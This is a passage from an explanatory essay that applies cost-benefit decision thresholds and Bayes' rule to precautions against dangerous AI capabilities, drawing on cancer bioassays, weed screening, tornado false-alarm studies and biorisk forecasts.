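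p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed hazard and a needless precaution are equally bad, the cut-off is a 50% probability of danger. It falls to 20% if the missed hazard is four times as bad, and to 9.1% if it is ten times as bad. These cut-offs hold only if the precaution works. A weak safeguard prevents less harm, so it is justified only at a higher probability of danger.

### What a positive test is worth

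A developer usually learns p from a test, and tests make mistakes. Suppose that 2% of models have a dangerous ability, and that a test catches 90% of those but also gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless models. Among 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 18 of them test positive. So do 98 of the 980 harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model with a positive result is dangerous is:

18 ÷ (18 + 98) = 15.5%

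That is above the 9.1% cut-off and below the 20% one, so the same result justifies the precaution if M is ten times F but not if it is four times F. Adding up the costs for all 1,000 models gives the same answer:

| Policy | Needless precautions | Missed hazards | Cost if M = 10F | Cost if M = 4F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 20 | 200F | 80F |
| Act on a positive test | 98 | 2 | 118F | 106F |
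| Always act | 980 | 0 | 980F | 980F |

With these error rates, the test is useful only if M is between about 5 and 441 times F. Below that range, a developer does better to ignore positive results. Above it, the two dangerous models among the 884 that pass would do enough harm to justify precautions for every model, whatever its test result.

The three rates in this example are invented. Nobody knows the real rates for AI, because developers have tested few models near a threshold and no known catastrophe has shown which test results were right.

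### Cancer tests and invasive plants

Researchers have applied this reasoning to real screening tests. In 1988 a group argued in *Nature* that lifetime cancer tests on rats and mice were not cost-effective for most chemicals, because the tests were slow and expensive and gave uncertain results.

Even an accurate test can cost more than it saves. Suppose one chemical in ten causes cancer in people, wrongly restricting a chemical costs $1 million, and missing a dangerous one costs $10 million. The 10% chance of danger is just above the cut-off, so without a test the best policy is to restrict every chemical. That wastes an average of 0.9 × $1 million, or $900,000, per chemical. Even a perfect test could save no more than this, and a two-year study of rats and mice can cost more. For a chemical in everyone's drinking water, both errors might cost a thousand times as much, and the study would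 easily save more than it costs.

The uncertainty of the results is also hard to measure. *Longer Rodent Bioassay Fails to Address 2-Year Bioassay's Flaws* (Manuppello and Willett, 2008) counted 259 substances that had caused cancer in at least one group of animals in US government tests. The National Toxicology Program, which ran the tests, later classed only 89 of them (34%) as known or probable human carcinogens, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed only 16. Manuppello and Willett both worked for the animal rights group PETA, which opposes such tests. The other substances are not all false alarms, since some may be unclassified only for lack of evidence about people.

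Australia screens plants before allowing their import, using a questionnaire on topics such as climate, seeds and whether the species is a weed elsewhere. Smith (1999), in *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, calculated what would happen if 2% of proposed plants were future weeds and the questionnaire were right 85% of the time. Of 1,000 plants, it would reject 17 of the 20 weeds along with 147 harmless species, so only about one rejected plant in ten would have become a weed.

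On these figures, rejecting the 164 plants is worthwhile only if admitting a weed does more than 8.6 times (147 ÷ 17) as much harm as losing a harmless plant. *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* (Lonsdale, 2010) summarises a 1999 paper by Lonsdale, Smith and Jim Fortune that used decision theory to work out when to ignore such predictions. The answer depends on this ratio.

The ratio may well be high, because most imported plants are of little use. Smith cites a study of 463 grasses and legumes brought to northern Australia as pasture. Fewer than 1% became useful without causing weed problems, while 13% became weeds. For the United States, *Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States* (2017) estimated that a traded species brings benefits of $281,000 to $410,000 and that an invasive one causes losses of $6.4 million to $9.3 million. Dividing the benefit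 by the loss gives a cut-off of about 4%. The loss is equivalent to F + M because it includes the benefit that an invasive plant also brings. Smith's rejected plants have a 10% chance of becoming weeds, which is well above the cut-off.

A more pessimistic review, *Weed risk assessment*, concludes that screening is usually too inaccurate, even after counting costs and benefits, because weeds are so rare among imported plants. The disagreement is partly about how far to trust the claimed accuracy. In the sample used to test the Australian questionnaire, 77% of the species were weeds, and many of the harmless species that resemble weeds were missing. Lonsdale adds that the people who score a screening test often already know which species are weeds, whereas medical researchers avoid this problem by blinding their assessors. AI developers have a similar problem when they design, run and judge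 their own tests.

### The cost of a biological threshold

To apply the rule to AI, a developer needs an estimate of the harm a dangerous capability would cause. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives one for biology. The experts' median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top virology team. That increase of 1.2 percentage points implies at least 0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 extra expected deaths a year.

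In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. The same calculation, 0.4% of 100,000, gives about 400 expected deaths. The true figure could be lower, because this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which might kill fewer than 100,000 people.

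Righetti converted such deaths into money by valuing each life at $8.75 million, a US government figure. He estimated that lone attackers would cause 12,000 extra deaths a year if AI gave substantial help with both laboratory work and planning. His estimate is much higher than the surveys' mainly because he assumed that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, while the survey calculations use the minimum of 100,000. The table applies his value of a life to all the estimates. The last column assumes that a test has left only a 15.5% chance that the model has the ability.

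| Source | Rise in yearly risk | Extra deaths a year | Most that safeguards should cost a year | The same, at a 15.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues | 0.3% to 0.7% | About 400 | $3.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk* | 0.3% to 1.5% | At least 1,200 | $10.5 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% to 0.6% | About 6,000 | $53 billion | $8 billion |
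| Righetti | 0.15% to 1.0% | About 12,000 | $105 billion | $16 billion |

The acceptable cost varies by a factor of 30, and this range leaves out much of the disagreement. The middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the starting risk between 0.005% and 1%. Calculations based on medians also give no extra weight to the highest estimates, which would raise an average considerably.

The amounts in the fourth column are upper limits because they assume that safeguards remove all of the added risk. In the first survey's influenza scenario, safeguards lowered the median from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction worth 850 lives or about $7.4 billion a year. According to the summary of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, even this partial reduction is demanding: governments would have to require that the most capable models stay proprietary, so nobody could download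 them, and major economies would have to make DNA companies screen their customers and orders. The cost of giving up downloadable models belongs in F, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

### Several thresholds for one ability

A single threshold is a poor fit for precautions whose costs differ widely. Suppose that missing a dangerous ability would cost $100 billion. With invented but plausible costs for four precautions, the cut-offs are:

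| Precaution | Cost if needless | Act if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring and further tests | $0.1 billion | 0.1% |
| Filters and account checks | $1 billion | 1% |
| Delayed or restricted release | $10 billion | 9.1% |
| A long halt to development | $25 billion | 20% |

One positive result from the imaginary test would mean a 15.5% chance of real danger, which would justify the first three precautions but not the fourth. If a second test had the same accuracy and made independent mistakes, a second positive result would raise the chance to 62%, enough to justify a halt. The second result would add much less if both tests shared a weakness, such as measuring only written knowledge.

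The historical cases support this division into light early steps and burdensome later ones. Storing the swine flu vaccine until the danger was clearer would have avoided most of the harm caused by the 1976 programme. The pause on recombinant DNA research was brief and easy to reverse. By contrast, many organisations paid for complete checks of equipment before Y2K, though a quick survey like Cambridge's would have found few serious faults.

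For the more burdensome steps, the evidence should come from a test as close as possible to the feared harm. The rat studies of saccharin showed little about ordinary consumers, and the written virology test showed little about beginners in a laboratory. Tests of actual embedded chips in 1999 pointed to a failure rate thousands of times lower than forecast. Direct tests can also raise an estimate, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks did for hacking.

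Direct tests take time, so the first trigger needs a margin. Basing that margin on when experts expect an ability would have been useless for the virology test, where AI matched the top team years before they expected. It is safer to use the largest recent jump between one model and the next. Even that fails if the test is all or nothing, as with the institute's hardest network. Counting how many stages of an attack a model completes gives earlier warning.

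Restrictions should also lapse on a set date unless new evidence supports them. Regular reviews let American regulators relax the recombinant DNA rules within a few years, while saccharin stayed under suspicion for decades. Setting the date in advance also gives a company less freedom to raise a threshold just when its newest model reaches it. But a date is a poor reason to take an irreversible step. A developer can restore a filter it removed too early, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

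### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Low thresholds produce many false alarms, and people may learn to ignore warnings as a result. Tornado warnings provide the best evidence on this, since about three quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes in different parts of the United States from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher, other conditions being equal. They had no direct record of who ignored a warning, so other differences between places could explain part of the effect.

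Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), asked people what they had done within a month of a warning. Residents were less likely to protect themselves in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. The study estimated that a 10-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting. Yet people had little idea how common false alarms were. Almost two thirds rated their frequency 1 or 2 out of 10, and the true local share did not predict the ratings after controlling for other factors. It is therefore unclear how false alarms could have changed people's behaviour, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

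*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study that surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern states, found no such effect. Respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, when the average in their counties was almost 90%. The actual false alarm rate did not predict whether they said they had taken action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. After a false alarm, 58% expected to be more likely to follow the next warning, although 44% expected to be more critical of it. What people say they will do is weaker evidence than deaths or recent behaviour, so this study does not refute the other two.

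The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes the meteorologist James Spann, who has "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in 2011, when almost 80% of the warnings around Birmingham, Alabama, were false. Since 2012 National Weather Service forecasters have changed their practice, issuing a smaller share of false alarms but missing more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that this trade-off saves few lives, because false alarms and shorter notice do about the same amount of harm.

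The cost rule can include lost trust as part of F. Suppose a false alarm about AI made people 5 percentage points less likely to act on the next warning, that the next warning had a 15.5% chance of being real, and that missing a real danger would cost $100 billion. The false alarm would cost an extra 0.05 × 0.155 × $100 billion, or about $0.8 billion. That would raise the cut-off for $1 billion filters only from 1.0% to 1.7%, but the cut-off for $0.1 billion of monitoring would rise from 0.1% to 0.9%. Companies can avoid most of this cost by starting cheap checks without announcing a danger. The comparison with tornadoes is also loose, because a siren is meant to make millions of people act, while a threshold mainly binds one company. For AI, the likelier damage is that companies use past false alarms to argue for looser rules.

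### Costs that are hard to count

The losses from delay are the most uncertain part of F. A company can estimate the sales it loses by holding back a model for a month, but nobody records the medical research or software repairs that people would have done with it. Restricting a model's hacking abilities also slows down defenders who need those abilities. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) includes the losses from delay when comparing toxicity tests. The same approach would suit AI, because a slow and thorough trial may finish only after newer models have replaced the one it tested.

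The cut-off is 1% for a $1 billion precaution and 20% for a $25 billion one, so if F is uncertain by a factor of 25, the cut-off is uncertain by roughly as much. The formula is still useful because it shows which costs a company would have to defend to justify its choice.

The formula works badly when the possible loss has no limit. As M grows, the cut-off approaches zero, so any story about human extinction, however unlikely, would justify any precaution. Putting a finite price on extinction does not solve the problem. At $8.75 million each, the lives of everyone now alive are worth about $72 quadrillion, so a probability of 1.4 in a million would justify a $100 billion precaution. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely. NASA's managers were wrong about the Shuttle's risk by a factor of more than 1,000, even though they had a record of rocket flights.

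Precautions can also do unlimited harm. If delaying AI might prevent people from stopping some other catastrophe, F has no limit either, and the formula gives no answer. A risk threshold of the kind Koessler and colleagues describe is one way to decide without assigning a value to extinction, but somebody still has to choose the threshold and estimate the probability.

### Precaution or resilience

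Supporters of the precautionary principle, such as Hansen and Tickner, point to lead in petrol and other hazards that caused damage for decades after the first warnings. Applied to AI, their argument favours low thresholds set well in advance, because a company that waits for proof of danger may by then have a finished model and a strong reason to sell it.

Wildavsky argued the opposite in the 1980s, that societies become safer mostly by trying things and recovering from mistakes, since they cannot predict which dangers will prove real. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about AI. They point out that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because the same persuasive email may be an advertisement or the start of a fraud. They expect restrictions on powerful models to become harder to enforce as the models get cheaper to build. Relying on a few companies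 to restrict access to dangerous abilities also leaves everyone exposed if one of them fails. They would put more effort into resilience, including stronger defences, incident reports and the ability to recover from attacks.

Resilience has a good record against failures that people can repair, such as small firms' Y2K faults, the 2015 power cut in Ukraine and the damage to Maersk's network. It is less reassuring for epidemics, because deaths can't be reversed and a new virus can spread around the world before a vaccine is ready. This is a reason to set biological thresholds lower than hacking thresholds, even though the evidence of what AI can do is stronger for hacking.

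The two approaches also work together, because resilience reduces M, the cost of a missed hazard. If better defences cut M from $100 billion to $25 billion, the cut-off for a $10 billion delay rises from 9.1% to 29%, so a developer can safely release more models. The safeguards in the first biology survey combined both approaches. They included screening DNA orders, which protects people whichever model an attacker uses.

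Thresholds give defenders time, though perhaps not much. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best models by less than a year, so even a threshold that every leading company respected would delay wide access to a dangerous ability by only months. That is long enough to fix many software flaws, but probably too short to set up DNA screening in every major economy.
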